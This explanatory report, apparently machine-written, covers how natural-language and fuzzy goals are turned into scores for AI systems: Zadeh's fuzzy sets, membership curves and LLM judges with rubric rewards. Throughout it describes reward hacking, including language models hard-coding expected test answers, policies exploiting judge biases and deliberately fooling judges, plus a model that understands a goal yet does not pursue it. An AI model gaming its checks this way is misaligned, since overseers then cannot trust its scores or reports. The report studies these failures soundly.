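# Goals stated in words: fuzzy and natural-language objectives for AI systems, and what optimisation does to them

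## Why give a machine a goal in words, and what can go wrong

A verbal goal for an AI system is an objective stated in ordinary language, such as "keep the room comfortably warm" or "give the urgent advice first", rather than as a formula or numerical target. People often give each other goals like these and mostly get roughly what they meant. But a computer that learns or searches needs a definite score for ranking outcomes, so some procedure has to turn the words into a score, and the machine then works to raise it.

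Two bodies of research are relevant here. The older one began in 1965, when Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, published a mathematical theory of classes without sharp boundaries. He later used it to develop a programme for calculating with everyday statements. The newer one includes work on large language models, which can assess whether an answer meets a stated goal, and AI safety research on what happens when a capable system optimises a score that only roughly matches what people want.

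### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

A system's objective is the quantity that its training or search is set up to maximise, and optimisation is the process of increasing that quantity. Training changes the policy, which is the system itself, seen as a rule that turns situations into actions or answers.

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they write down something related that a computer can measure, called a proxy. The usual example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted a policy that would complete the race, and they rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The policy learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly (Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, 2021; Maier, Maier and David, *Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025). Proxy gaming, which most machine-learning papers call reward hacking, means raising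 a proxy without achieving the goal it stands for, or while damaging that goal. It also happens well outside games. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions language models that pass a programmer's tests by hard-coding the expected answers.

Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: once people start aiming at a measure, it stops being a reliable guide to the thing they wanted to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens during training. A proxy is faulty when it ranks outcomes differently from how people would rank them. (A proxy that doubled every true value would do no harm, since the best outcome would still come first.) Early in training the ranking is mostly right, so higher scores generally go with better work. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy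 towards unusual outputs, of a kind rarely used in building the scorer, and superficial signs of quality start to dominate their scores.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked both proxy and true reward while training a legal-reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy rose from -0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward fluctuated around zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Every surface feature moved in the direction the proxy rewarded, but the legal answers got neither better nor worse. Under a stricter definition, which Wang and colleagues take from earlier work by Skalse and others, "reward hacking" requires the true reward to fall. The legal model would not qualify, though it does count as proxy gaming in the looser sense above.

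Whether optimising a proxy harder is useful, useless or harmful depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. If $G$ is how well a system does what people want and $M$ is its proxy score, the error is $\xi = M - G$. Some of the systems with the highest $M$ score well because $G$ is high and others because $\xi$ is high, and whichever quantity takes extreme values more often will account for most of them. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka made this precise in results that Maier and colleagues build on. If extreme values are more common in $G$, further optimisation keeps helping. As they become more common in $\xi$, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the top scorers falls towards zero and then turns negative, at which point further optimisation makes things worse.

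Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on optimisation. That last step is a judgement, because the proofs cover particular families of distributions and, as they point out, nobody can measure how extreme values of $G$ are distributed when nobody can write $G$ down. A more modest claim does seem settled. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from the literature that the gap widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends.

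### Words without sharp edges

A fuzzy set is a class without a sharp boundary. Things belong to it to a degree between 0 and 1, whereas each thing is either in or out of an ordinary set. In an example from Zadeh (1999), *From Computing with Numbers to Computing with Words*, John is proficient in English to degree 1, in French to degree 0.7 and in German to degree 0.6. For values on a scale, such as ages or temperatures, a curve called the membership function gives the degree for each value.

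This report also uses two more of Zadeh's terms. A linguistic variable is a quantity whose values are words, such as temperature with the values cold, warm and hot. A granule is a group of values that people treat alike and label with one word. We can divide age crisply into years, or fuzzily into granules such as "young", "middle-aged" and "old", with gradual boundaries between them.

The following chapters use the example of a heating controller throughout. Its instruction is to *keep the room comfortably warm and use little energy*. This is about as simple as a verbal goal gets, but it is still unclear in several ways that people tend to lump together.

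"Warm" is vague because no exact temperature separates a cool room from a warm one, and a better thermometer would not find one. A fuzzy set suits this kind of unclarity. "Use little energy" is ambiguous, since it could refer to the electricity the heater draws, the heat that ends up in the room, or the bill. Someone has to choose among these meanings before a degree between 0 and 1 is any help, because each would need its own curve. Uncertainty is a third problem. The controller may not know whether somebody has left a window open, but this is a plain fact that a sensor could detect. Degrees are easy to confuse with probabilities because both are numbers between 0 and 1. However, "this room is warm to degree 0.7" describes how well the word "warm" fits a room whose temperature everyone may know exactly, not a 70 per cent chance that the room is warm.

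AI safety writers also use "fuzzy" in their own sense. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria for success, so that reasonable experts may disagree about the result. One example is judging what a research paper implies. Such a task may not involve a fuzzy set, and experts may disagree because of vagueness, ambiguity, missing facts or some mixture of these.

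### Zadeh's case for computing with words

The idea of a fuzzy *goal* is nearly as old as the fuzzy set. In a 1961 passage that he later quoted as the origin of his theory, Zadeh complained that the criteria for judging a man-made system are mostly far from precise. He and the mathematician Richard Bellman then studied decisions in which the goals and constraints are fuzzy even if the system under control is not, in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment* (1970). One of their constraints is that a cost should not be "substantially higher" than some fixed figure. The heating case is similar, because the physics of a radiator is precise enough but the definition of success is not. Bellman and Zadeh also claimed that the main difference between human and machine intelligence may lie in people's ability to handle fuzzy concepts and respond to fuzzy instructions, which the computers of the time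 could not do.

Computing with words was Zadeh's programme for closing that gap. It translates each statement in natural language into a fuzzy constraint on some variable, a step he later called precisiation. "Mary is young" becomes a constraint on Mary's age, and the fuzzy set *young* assigns each age a degree of possibility. Rules of inference then derive new constraints from these, and a last step translates the result back into words. For example, "Carol lives near Mary" and "Mary lives near Pat" might yield "Carol lives not far from Pat". A machine with a verbal goal needs only the translation into a constraint. Once "the room is warm" has become a constraint on temperature, the degree to which the actual temperature satisfies it can serve as a score.

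Zadeh gave two main reasons for using words instead of numbers. The available information may be too imprecise to justify numbers, or the task may tolerate imprecision, which allows a solution that takes fewer resources, is more robust and is closer to how people see the matter. His example of the second is parking a car, which is easy because nobody needs the final position to be exact to the millimetre. In a longer list he added that numerical computing cannot solve some problems, and that some concepts, such as causality, are too complex to define by numerical criteria. This last reason is the most interesting for AI goals, because "helpful" and "fair" also seem too complex to define that way.

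Zadeh's theory drew harsh criticism, which he reprinted. The control theorist Rudolph Kalman heard him speak in 1972 and called fuzzification "a kind of scientific permissiveness". William Kahan, a computer scientist whose office was a few doors from Zadeh's, said in 1975 that ordinary logic would better solve every problem he could think of, and that the theory would encourage imprecise thinking. Zadeh answered that people drive through heavy traffic and summarise stories without measuring or computing anything.

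The answer shows that competent action does not require measurements, but not that a calculus of fuzzy sets is the way to reproduce that competence, and later progress has counted against that idea. In 1999 Zadeh listed human-level translation and summarising nontrivial stories among the things machines could not do. Language models now do both well, and they learned how from huge quantities of text, without anyone defining a membership function. Kahan's confidence in ordinary logic has held up less well than his worry that a loosely worded goal can hide the fact that nobody has decided what they want.

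### Two routes from a sentence to a score

There are two ways to make a verbal goal usable. In the older one, an engineer picks a measurable quantity for each word and draws a fixed curve over it. In the newer one, a language model judges what the system did against the wording of the goal and returns a verdict or a score.

A fixed curve gives the same degree for the same temperature every time, and anyone can inspect it. But it needs a measurement as input. A thermometer and an electricity meter cover most of the heating goal, whereas no instrument measures whether a reply gave the *urgent* advice first. A judge can score that goal because it has learned a lot about how people use the word "urgent", but the score then depends on a second model. Wang and colleagues describe the target as a compressed version of another model's approximation to human values, rather than of human values themselves.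 The target inherits that model's blind spots, and a policy in training can learn to exploit them.

Some systems combine a goal in words with a numerical score. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) describes EUREKA, in which the language model GPT-4 reads a description of a task and the program code of the simulated environment, writes a reward function, and revises it in light of training results. Its reward functions beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robotics tasks. The robot itself trains on ordinary code, so it could game the reward in the same way as any other fixed numerical score. Evidence about one of these arrangements does not automatically apply to another, because a loophole in a numerical score and a bias in a judge are different faults that different people would have to find.

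### Do words carry what numbers lose?

Su and colleagues argue strongly for giving AI systems goals in words. An engineer who rewards warehouse robots for picking up screws may find them repeatedly picking up and dropping the same screw. Su and colleagues blame the translation of intent into a number. "Collaborate efficiently" means little duplicated effort, a sensible division of tasks, smooth handovers and graceful recovery from failure, and a weighted sum of task completions and collisions leaves out most of this. "Language preserves intent", they write. The instruction "Collaborate efficiently" also applies to two robots or twenty, in a warehouse or a hospital, while hand-tuned weights don't transfer so easily. People with no training in the field can also read the instruction and object to it.

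Much of this is right, especially the part about reading and objecting, but the evidence is weaker than the rhetoric suggests. EUREKA's successes are in tasks like manipulation and locomotion, where it is fairly easy to tell whether the robot did what was asked, so they provide little evidence about words like "smoothly". Su and colleagues call theirs a position that still needs experiments, and they propose five. They also concede that an instruction such as "agents should cooperate" might mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping, and that different models, or one model under different prompts, may derive quite different reward functions from it. Meaning is therefore still lost in translation, but the loss now happens inside the language model instead of in the engineer's work, which makes it harder to see.

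Carlsmith goes further in a report on whether advanced AI might seek power over people. He imagines a future technique that would let designers give a system any objective they can express in English, with the sentences "accurately, common-sensically, and charitably construed". Such a system would not behave like the genie of folklore, who grants the letter of a wish. But Carlsmith still lists English sentences among the proxies that can go wrong, alongside hand-coded objectives, clicks, profits and human ratings, and he makes no exception for sentences read charitably. Any of these proxies may contain too little information to produce the intended behaviour in every situation the system meets.

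The heating goal shows how this could happen. A controller with power over the vents can keep the room warm on very little energy by letting in no fresh air, which the goal does not mention. A charitable reader would easily supply the missing condition, and the optimists are right that good interpretation prevents many silly failures. It helps less when charitable readers would disagree. The instruction doesn't specify whether, in a bitterly cold week with high prices, the household would rather be slightly chilly or pay more, and the household itself may not have decided. Maier and colleagues likewise observe that human preferences in general are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases open.

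Carlsmith distinguishes these problems from one that better wording does not fix: a system may understand a goal perfectly and not pursue it. If designers trained sophisticated agents to obtain bananas in a world full of people, he suggests, the agents might come to know exactly what people mean by "aligned behaviour", and behave that way whenever someone rewarded them with bananas. Even training on a flawless criterion does not guarantee that a system adopts the matching aim. A system trained to reach the exit of a maze may learn to look for green arrows if a green arrow always marks the exit.

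Both literatures discuss compression, but they judge it differently. Zadeh praised granules as a form of data compression because one word covers many values, and nobody has to attend to differences that do not matter. Wang and colleagues blame compression for reward hacking. The scorers they discuss also group many behaviours together, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same mark, and optimisation drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. A score that ignores differences is convenient when nobody cares about them, but it leaves a loophole when someone does, and a strong optimiser will search for such loopholes.

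Whether a machine should have its goal in words depends on three questions, and a goal can do well on one and badly on another. The first is whether anyone can specify the goal so that the score follows what people mean by "comfortably warm" and "little energy". The second is whether the score resists gaming, or whether the controller can raise it by heating the corner with the thermometer and leaving the rest of the room cold. The third is whether the words keep their meaning. If engineers adjust the curve for "warm" a little each winter to save energy, the display may eventually read "warm" when everyone in the room is wearing a coat.

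## Giving a word a curve

To turn "comfortably warm" into a fuzzy set, someone has to choose the quantity to measure, decide which words people may use for it, collect judgements about those words, fit a curve to the judgements, and check the curve with the people it will affect. Engineers often do only the fitting. Mendel (2002), in *An Architecture for Making Judgments Using Computing with Words*, says the designer usually picks an arbitrary number of fuzzy sets to cover the range, then labels them just as arbitrarily with terms like "small positive" or "medium positive". He accepts this when the rules come from data but finds it questionable when they come from people, because "machines do not care about words, but people do".

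### Two curves for the heating goal

Suppose the household settles on the air temperature in the living room, $t$ in °C, for "comfortably warm", and on the electricity the heater draws in a day, $e$ in kilowatt-hours, for "little energy". The engineer then draws these curves:

$$
\mu_{\text{warm}}(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t\le 17\\ (t-17)/3 & 17<t<20\\ 1 & 20\le t\le 23\\ (26-t)/3 & 23<t<26\\ 0 & t\ge 26\end{cases}
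\qquad
\mu_{\text{little}}(e)=\begin{cases}1 & e\le 10\\ (30-e)/20 & 10<e<30\\ 0 & e\ge 30\end{cases}
$$

A room at 19 °C is comfortably warm to degree 0.67, and so is a room at 24 °C, which is slightly too hot. Anything from 20 to 23 °C scores 1, so raising the temperature from 21 to 22 °C doesn't improve the score. Using 18 kWh in a day counts as "little energy" to degree 0.6. The slopes are straight because straight lines are convenient, though the word "warm" doesn't require them.

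Choosing the wrong quantity to score does more damage than choosing the wrong formula. Suppose the room spends twelve hours of a day at 17 °C and twelve at 25 °C. The average temperature is 21 °C, so an engineer who scores the daily average gives the day a perfect 1. An engineer who uses the same curve and thermometer but scores each hour and averages the scores gets 0.17, because half the hours score 0 and the other half score 0.33.

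*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) imagines an AI investment adviser whose client wants a comfortable retirement. Its designers first tell it to maximise her expected wealth, and it takes wild risks. They then tell it to maximise the probability of a "minimum comfortable amount" of wealth. She retires rich on paper, but with assets she cannot sell in quantity without wrecking their price. A carefully surveyed curve for "comfortable" would not have helped her, because it would still have rated comfort by paper wealth.

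### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

The best evidence of how much depends on these early choices comes from an experiment that involved no vague word. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, three academics from the US military academy at West Point and a law professor, asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. They presented the experiment at a 2013 conference on robots and law in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which later became a chapter of the book *Robot Law*.

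Each programmer worked separately to write a program that issued mock tickets, using the speeds a car's on-board computer had recorded over an hour-long commute and the speed limits for the route. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

The programmers disagreed about what to count. The meaning of "faster than" can't have been in dispute, because speed and limit were both plain numbers. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes a passage of the study that lists some of the choices. A car that stays over the limit for a minute produces a long run of readings, and the programmers had to decide whether these were many offences or one, and whether a longer run made the offence worse. They also had to decide whether to tolerate small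 excesses, as police officers usually do. On hilly roads, the car went over the limit even with its cruise control set to it.

The programmers were computer science students with no training in law, and a range describes the most extreme programs, not the typical one. Still, Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all but one refused. The other student would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

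A fuzzy set could deal with some of this. Membership in "speeding" could rise from 0 at the limit to 1 at ten miles an hour above it, roughly the tolerance officers apply by instinct. But a programmer can't use a membership function to decide whether forty readings in a row are one offence or forty. Someone with the authority to decide that has to do so before anyone draws a curve, just as someone has to decide whether to average the temperature over the day.

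### Asking people where the word applies

Once the quantity is fixed, researchers need to find out how people use the words. In direct rating, they name a temperature, say 19 °C, and ask each person how well "comfortably warm" fits it on a scale from 0 to 1. The average answer at each temperature gives a point on the curve. The method is simple, and researchers can put the same question to a language model. But hardly anyone has a view on whether 19 °C should score 0.6 or 0.7, so respondents make up a number.

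An interval is easier to give than a curve. Mendel reports a survey in which students saw sixteen phrases in random order, from "none" through "some" and "a fair amount" to "a maximum amount", and marked where each began and ended on a scale from 0 to 10. From the seventy usable forms, he calculated the average of each end point and how much it varied between people. Five of the phrases were enough to cover the whole scale, but neighbouring phrases overlapped properly only when he included that variation. In *Advances in linguistic data-oriented uncertainty modeling, reasoning, and intelligent decision making*, Rajati (2015) models much larger vocabularies on percentage scales, with 34 expressions of probability and 24 quantifiers.

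In 2008, Feilong Liu and Jerry Mendel turned this kind of survey into a procedure called the interval approach. It discards nonsensical answers and outliers, then replaces each remaining interval with a simple curve that has the same centre and spread, treating all values inside the interval as equally likely. For a word in the middle of the scale, the curve is a triangle whose base is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the interval. Someone who says "comfortably warm" runs from 19 to 24 °C therefore contributes a triangle that starts near 18, peaks at 21.5 and ends near 25. The model of the word is a band wide enough to contain everybody's triangles.

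Wu, Mendel and Coupland (2012), in *Enhanced Interval Approach for Encoding Words Into Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Sets*, found limitations in the original procedure and revised it. Wagner, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *From interval-valued data to general type-2 fuzzy sets*, object to the cleaning itself, because removing outliers can remove important information. Their alternative keeps every answer. In its simplest form, the degree of a temperature is the share of answers whose interval contains it. They also separate disagreement between people from changes in one person's answers on different occasions, which a single average would mix together.

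Wagner and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument when the word states a goal. If four members of a household are comfortable at 20 °C and a grandmother only at 24, a statistical filter may well discard the grandmother's answer. That would be sensible in a study of what English speakers mean by "warm", where one odd answer is probably a slip, but the controller is going to heat her room, so her answer should count.

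A word's meaning may also depend on context. Mendel was interested in programs that judge social behaviour such as flirting, but his students judged the phrases without any topic in mind. He leaves open whether "some" covers the same part of the scale in "some touching" as on its own. Novák (2008), in *Modeling with words*, builds context into the definition. Someone has to specify each context with three numbers: a left bound, a typical middle value and a right bound, such as 0, 45 and 100 for people's ages. The meaning of "small" is then a function that produces a different fuzzy set for each context. This fits how people talk, since a small amount of energy for a hotel is a large amount for a flat.

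The last step is to take the curve back to the people who answered and let them test it on examples. An engineer might set the room to 18.5 °C, tell the residents that the controller scores it at 0.5, and ask whether they agree that it is halfway to comfortable. The check needs repeating whenever someone adjusts the curve.

Leaving this step to the people who made the translation would be a mistake, even if they include an expert. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) watched fifteen teams turn part of the US bankruptcy code into software for the public. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The tools mostly gave incorrect advice and presented the law as stricter than it is, even when the team had a legal expert, and the participants did not notice the errors. Fifteen teams are not many, and a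 statute is harder to translate than a thermostat's goal, but the finding counts against the common suggestion that adding one expert will fix the problem.

### What a degree of 0.67 means

"19 °C is comfortably warm to degree 0.67" could mean several things. Dubois and Prade (1996), in *New Trends and Open Problems in Fuzzy Logic and Approximate Reasoning*, distinguish fuzzy sets that express similarity, preference and uncertainty. *The legacy of 50 years of fuzzy sets* draws much the same distinction between a group with borderline members, a preference profile and a plausibility distribution.

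On the similarity reading, 0.67 is how similar a room at 19 °C is to clear cases of a comfortably warm room. On the uncertainty reading, it is how plausible 19 °C is as the actual temperature when all you know is that a friend called the room comfortably warm. On the preference reading, it is how acceptable the household finds a room at 19 °C.

The same curve can serve all three readings, which is why people confuse them. But a goal needs the preference reading, because the machine will act to raise the number. A weather forecast of "a hard frost" also gives every temperature a degree, but in the uncertainty sense, and a heating system should not treat the forecast as a target. Zadeh's "Mary is young" likewise describes Mary without expressing a wish about her age, so translating a sentence into a constraint produces a goal only if somebody adds that they want the constraint satisfied.

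Similarity comes closer to preference, but the two can still differ. A room at 27 °C is a good example of a warm room, yet many people would hate to sit in it. The curve for the heating goal falls again above 23 °C only because the word "comfortably" makes preference part of the goal.

When surveyed, Mendel's students said which part of a scale they associated with a phrase, not how much of anything they would *like*. An engineer who uses the resulting vocabulary as a list of goals is therefore treating descriptions as preferences. To get a preference curve, it would be better to ask residents at what temperature they would start to mind and at what temperature they would find the room unacceptable.

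Dubois and Prade stress that the readings also need different arithmetic. If two statements are vague but not uncertain, a formula can compute the degree of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B. For uncertain statements, the separate plausibilities don't determine the joint one. For example, it may be entirely plausible that a window is open, that it is shut, and that it is raining. "Open and raining" may then be entirely plausible too, but "open and shut" is impossible. A designer who combines a preference degree for warmth and a plausibility degree for the window in one formula will get a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't measure anything.

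### "Very" and "more or less"

People rarely stop at one adjective, and a household might ask for *very* little energy. Linguists call words such as "very" and "roughly" hedges. Zadeh proposed treating them as operations on the curve, so that nobody has to draw a new one for each phrase. "Very" squares the degree and "more or less" takes its square root:

$$
\mu_{\text{very }A}(x)=\mu_A(x)^2,\qquad \mu_{\text{more or less }A}(x)=\sqrt{\mu_A(x)}
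$$

Applied to the energy curve, the rules give these degrees:

| Energy used in a day | "little" | "very little" | "more or less little" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kWh | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 kWh | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 20 kWh | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 26 kWh | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Whatever is very little is also little, and the rules preserve this relationship. The square of a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than the number, so "little" always scores at least as high as "very little". Many practical systems don't preserve the relationship. Novák points to the common design in which a row of separate triangles stands for "very small", "small", "medium" and so on. In that design, zero is very small but not small at all, which contradicts ordinary English, so he concludes that the words there are only labels.

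Squaring is a convenient default that keeps the phrases in the right order, but it puts the points where their curves reach 1 and 0 in the wrong places. In the first row of the table, a day on 10 kWh counts fully as "little", and because 1 squared is 1, it also counts fully as "very little". A household that asks for very little energy surely wants less than that. Moving the whole curve down by a few kilowatt-hours would be closer to what the phrase means. At the other end, 30 kWh scores 0 under every hedge, however loosely someone is speaking.

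Squaring also never reverses the order of two outcomes, so a controller whose only goal was "very little energy" would rank any two days exactly as it would under "little energy". The hedge makes a difference when the controller weighs that goal against another, because a 14 kWh day then scores 0.64 instead of 0.80. If the exact phrase matters, an engineer can skip the squaring rule and survey people about the whole phrase. Mendel did this with "very little", which was one of his sixteen entries and had its own end points.

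### Is a number too exact for a vague word?

An obvious objection to everything above is that the engineer's curve is more precise than the word "warm". The curve scores 19 °C at 0.67 and 19.1 °C at 0.70, but no fact about English or the household supports that second decimal place. The fuzzy set was supposed to preserve the word's vagueness, and it seems to have replaced one sharp boundary with infinitely many exact degrees.

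Mendel accepts the complaint against ordinary fuzzy sets, which he calls type-1. He argues that words mean different things to different people, and that all of this uncertainty disappears once a designer chooses a type-1 curve, because the curve is "totally precise". He proposes type-2 fuzzy sets instead, in which the degree of membership is itself fuzzy. In the version he recommends, each temperature gets a range of degrees of membership, with no value in the range favoured over another. Plotted over all temperatures, the ranges form a band, which he calls the footprint of uncertainty. The interval approach produces the same kind of band.

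Suppose the least demanding resident finds the room unacceptable at 16 °C and entirely comfortable from 19 °C, while the most demanding finds it unacceptable at 18 °C and comfortable from 21 °C. At 19 °C the first resident's degree is 1 and the second's is 0.33. A type-2 set records the range from 0.33 to 1, so anyone reading the model can see that the residents disagree.

Mendel built this into a design that he calls the perceptual computer, which takes words in and gives words out. It has three parts. An encoder looks up each incoming word and returns its type-2 set, prepared in advance from surveys. An engine then applies if-then rules, such as "if the room is a bit chilly and electricity is expensive, raise the heating slightly", and turns the combined result into an interval $[y_l, y_r]$. It reduces the interval to its midpoint,

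$$
O=\tfrac{1}{2}(y_l+y_r),
$$

and a decoder finds the word in the vocabulary that fits this number best. Later versions have advised on investments and helped journal editors to combine the verbal judgements of reviewers.

Because wide bands overlap, fewer words can cover a scale, and a system needs fewer rules. With three inputs, a complete set has $6^3 = 216$ rules if each input has six words, and 27 if each has three. Mendel warns that people have great difficulty relating more than two things at a time, so goals with many parts would need a different structure. Nobody had published one for type-2 systems when he wrote.

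Most perceptual computers give advice, but the same techniques can also steer a system towards a goal stated in words. Rajati's dissertation describes a method for moving a quantity from "low" to "high" through intermediate goals such as "medium", which he tested on simulated oil wells.

The type-2 set answers part of the complaint, because its band shows disagreement between people that a single curve hides. But the edges of the band are as exact as the old curve was. Mendel admits that there is no unique choice of band, and no theory for deciding how much of the variation between respondents it should keep. If it keeps all of the variation, neighbouring words may overlap too much to be useful. Someone therefore picks a fraction to keep, which is another precise number with little justification.

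The larger problem is the last step, where the perceptual computer takes a midpoint to get the single number an optimiser needs to rank outcomes. In the example above, the midpoint of 0.33 and 1 is 0.67, the same value the original curve gave for 19 °C. The optimiser chooses using this number, which no longer shows the disagreement that the earlier steps preserved.

A designer can instead score each temperature by the bottom of its range, which protects the most demanding resident, or by the top, which favours the one who would rather save money. A controller could also stop and ask whenever the ranges for two settings overlap. All of these options use information that a type-1 curve would have lost, but each involves a decision about whose comfort counts, which the mathematics of type-2 sets doesn't determine.

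A simpler reply, which needs no new kind of set, is to check whether the doubtful digits change anything. If the curve for "comfortably warm" starts to rise at 16 °C instead of 17, the degree at 19 °C goes from 0.67 to 0.75, but the controller still scores 19 above 18 and 20 above 19. For a single goal, most of the false precision is harmless. It matters when a second goal conflicts with the first. Saving energy pushes the temperature down, so in winter the controller will tend to settle on the rising slope or at its top, around 20 °C. A mistake there leaves people cold every evening, while a mistake of the same size at 25 °C may never matter, so an engineer with limited time for interviews should spend it on the cold side of the curve.

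## Letting a language model judge the words

The curves for the heating goal needed a thermometer and an electricity meter, but many goals have no such instrument. Suppose a gas company runs an online advice service and wants it to *give the urgent advice first*, and to be clear, safe and honest. Counting the words per sentence would be a poor measure of clarity, because short sentences can be baffling and a policy trained on the count would just learn to write short ones. A survey could find out which part of a 0-to-10 clarity scale people call "clear", but the machine would still need a way to place a new answer on that scale.

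People can usually look at an answer and say whether it is clear. A language model acting as judge can do this for them, without anyone having to define clarity first. The drawback is that nobody can plot the model's standard for "clear" and show it to the customers. The way to find out how the model applies the word is to collect its verdicts on many answers and compare them with people's.

### One step of training

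A customer writes that the kitchen smells of gas and also asks how to cut the heating bill. The company has a rubric for this message, a list of criteria in natural language, usually with weights. Under this rubric, the answer should tell the customer to leave the house and phone the emergency line before anything else, give the right number, and be clear enough for a frightened person to follow.

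The policy writes several different answers to the same message, which it can do because it picks its words partly at random. A program checks the phone number in each answer, and a judge gives verdicts on the other two criteria. A fixed rule, here a plain average, turns the verdicts into a single number, the reward $r_i$. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

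$$
A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}
$$

It adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Four invented answers show the arithmetic:

| Answer | Urgent advice first | Right number | Clear | Reward | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to leave and phone, then discusses the bill | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.07 |
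| Opens with a long thank-you, then does the same | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | +0.53 |
| Discusses the bill first and the gas last | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Discusses the bill first, wrong number, rambling | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 | −1.60 |

The third answer could get someone killed, but it contributes nothing to the update because its reward equals the group's average. Since only differences within the group matter, a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm. But if the judge overrates only answers that open with the word "Urgent", the policy learns to open with that word. If all four answers earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from this message.

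Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model in this way to answer questions about pictures, with eight answers per question. They call a criterion verifiable if a program can check a value taken from the answer, such as a time or an option letter, and fuzzy if checking it requires understanding language. This is another use of "fuzzy" that doesn't require a fuzzy set. The judge gets the question, the answer, the criterion and a written reference, but not the picture, because a judge that saw the picture might work out the right answer itself and then credit a policy that never stated it.

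The model's average score on fifteen public tests rose from 73.5 to 78.2. A model trained on the same data, but only on the final answer, scored 77.4. Most of those tests have right answers, so the gain is poor evidence that such training makes a system clearer or more honest.

Before any special training, the judge used by Yu and colleagues gave the correct credit on 77.0 per cent of fuzzy criteria, and afterwards on 93.1 per cent. "Correct" means that it matched the median verdict of several stronger models, so a blind spot that those models share would not show up as an error. They also wrote 1,000 deliberately bad answers. When an answer was wrong but plausible, the system gave undeserved credit on 8.7 per cent of fuzzy criteria and 3.2 per cent of verifiable ones. When an answer was designed to fool the system, the rates were 13.7 per cent for fuzzy criteria and 21.4 per cent for verifiable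 ones. For verifiable criteria, a language model has to extract the value before the program can check it, and an attacker can mislead that model too.

### From a constitution to rubrics

The practice goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful without any human labels for harm. People wrote only a short list of principles, called the constitution. One motive was speed, because Anthropic could change the objective without collecting new human feedback. Another was openness, and *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) also stresses that people can read the principles. However, people can read a principle without knowing how the judging model will apply it.

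Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, set out the method in five steps. They collect questions that might provoke bad behaviour, and a language model writes two answers to each. A second model is then given both answers, one principle picked at random, and a multiple-choice question about which answer is better. Its probabilities for the two options become training data for a third model, the preference model, which learns to score individual answers. Finally, the policy is trained on those scores. The preference model, not the model that reads the principles, evaluates the policy's answers in this last step, so any mistakes it makes in learning from the comparisons add to the second model's own mistakes.

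A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt. In 2025, researchers turned to rubrics written for the individual prompt, usually by another language model. A principle such as "be safe" might become "tell the customer to leave the house" when the customer's message mentions gas. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe a constitution as a distribution $P(\mathcal{R})$ over possible criteria before the prompt $x$ is known, and a rubric as coming from $P(\mathcal{R}\mid x)$, the distribution once it is known. They add that most systems don't calculate any such distribution and produce only one list of criteria.

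According to Shan and Shao, technical reports suggest that developers now use rubric-like criteria to train production models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. The GLM-5 report names expressiveness, creativity and coherence among its criteria for chat, qualities that no instrument measures. Developers only partly document how they use such criteria, so outsiders can't tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from them.

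### Yes, no, or something in between

A yes-or-no verdict is easy to add up, and it is easy to dispute because a critic can point to the answer and the criterion. But it imposes a sharp cutoff on a word that applies by degrees. An answer that gives the urgent advice in its second sentence gets the same "no" as one that gives it in the last paragraph, so the policy gets no reward for moving the advice earlier until the verdict changes to "yes".

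Yu and colleagues soften this for their fuzzy criteria by allowing a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1. The credit still moves in jumps, whereas the curve for "warm" rose gradually. The middle value rewards partial success, but the judge now has two boundaries to place, and judges will disagree most often about answers close to either one.

Yu and colleagues don't let their rubric writer present a fuzzy criterion as a checkable one. Without this rule, the writer could ask a language model whether the answer correctly describes a man in a red hat to the left of a bicycle, then have a program confirm that the reply was "true". The program would only be checking the language model's judgement, which a yes-or-no format doesn't make more reliable.

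Constitutional AI has a model choose the better of two answers instead of rating each on a scale. People often find it easier to say which of two explanations is clearer than to say how clear each one is, and the same may be true of models. The weakness of this method is that one answer is always preferred, even if both give the customer dangerous advice, such as using a lit match to find a gas leak.

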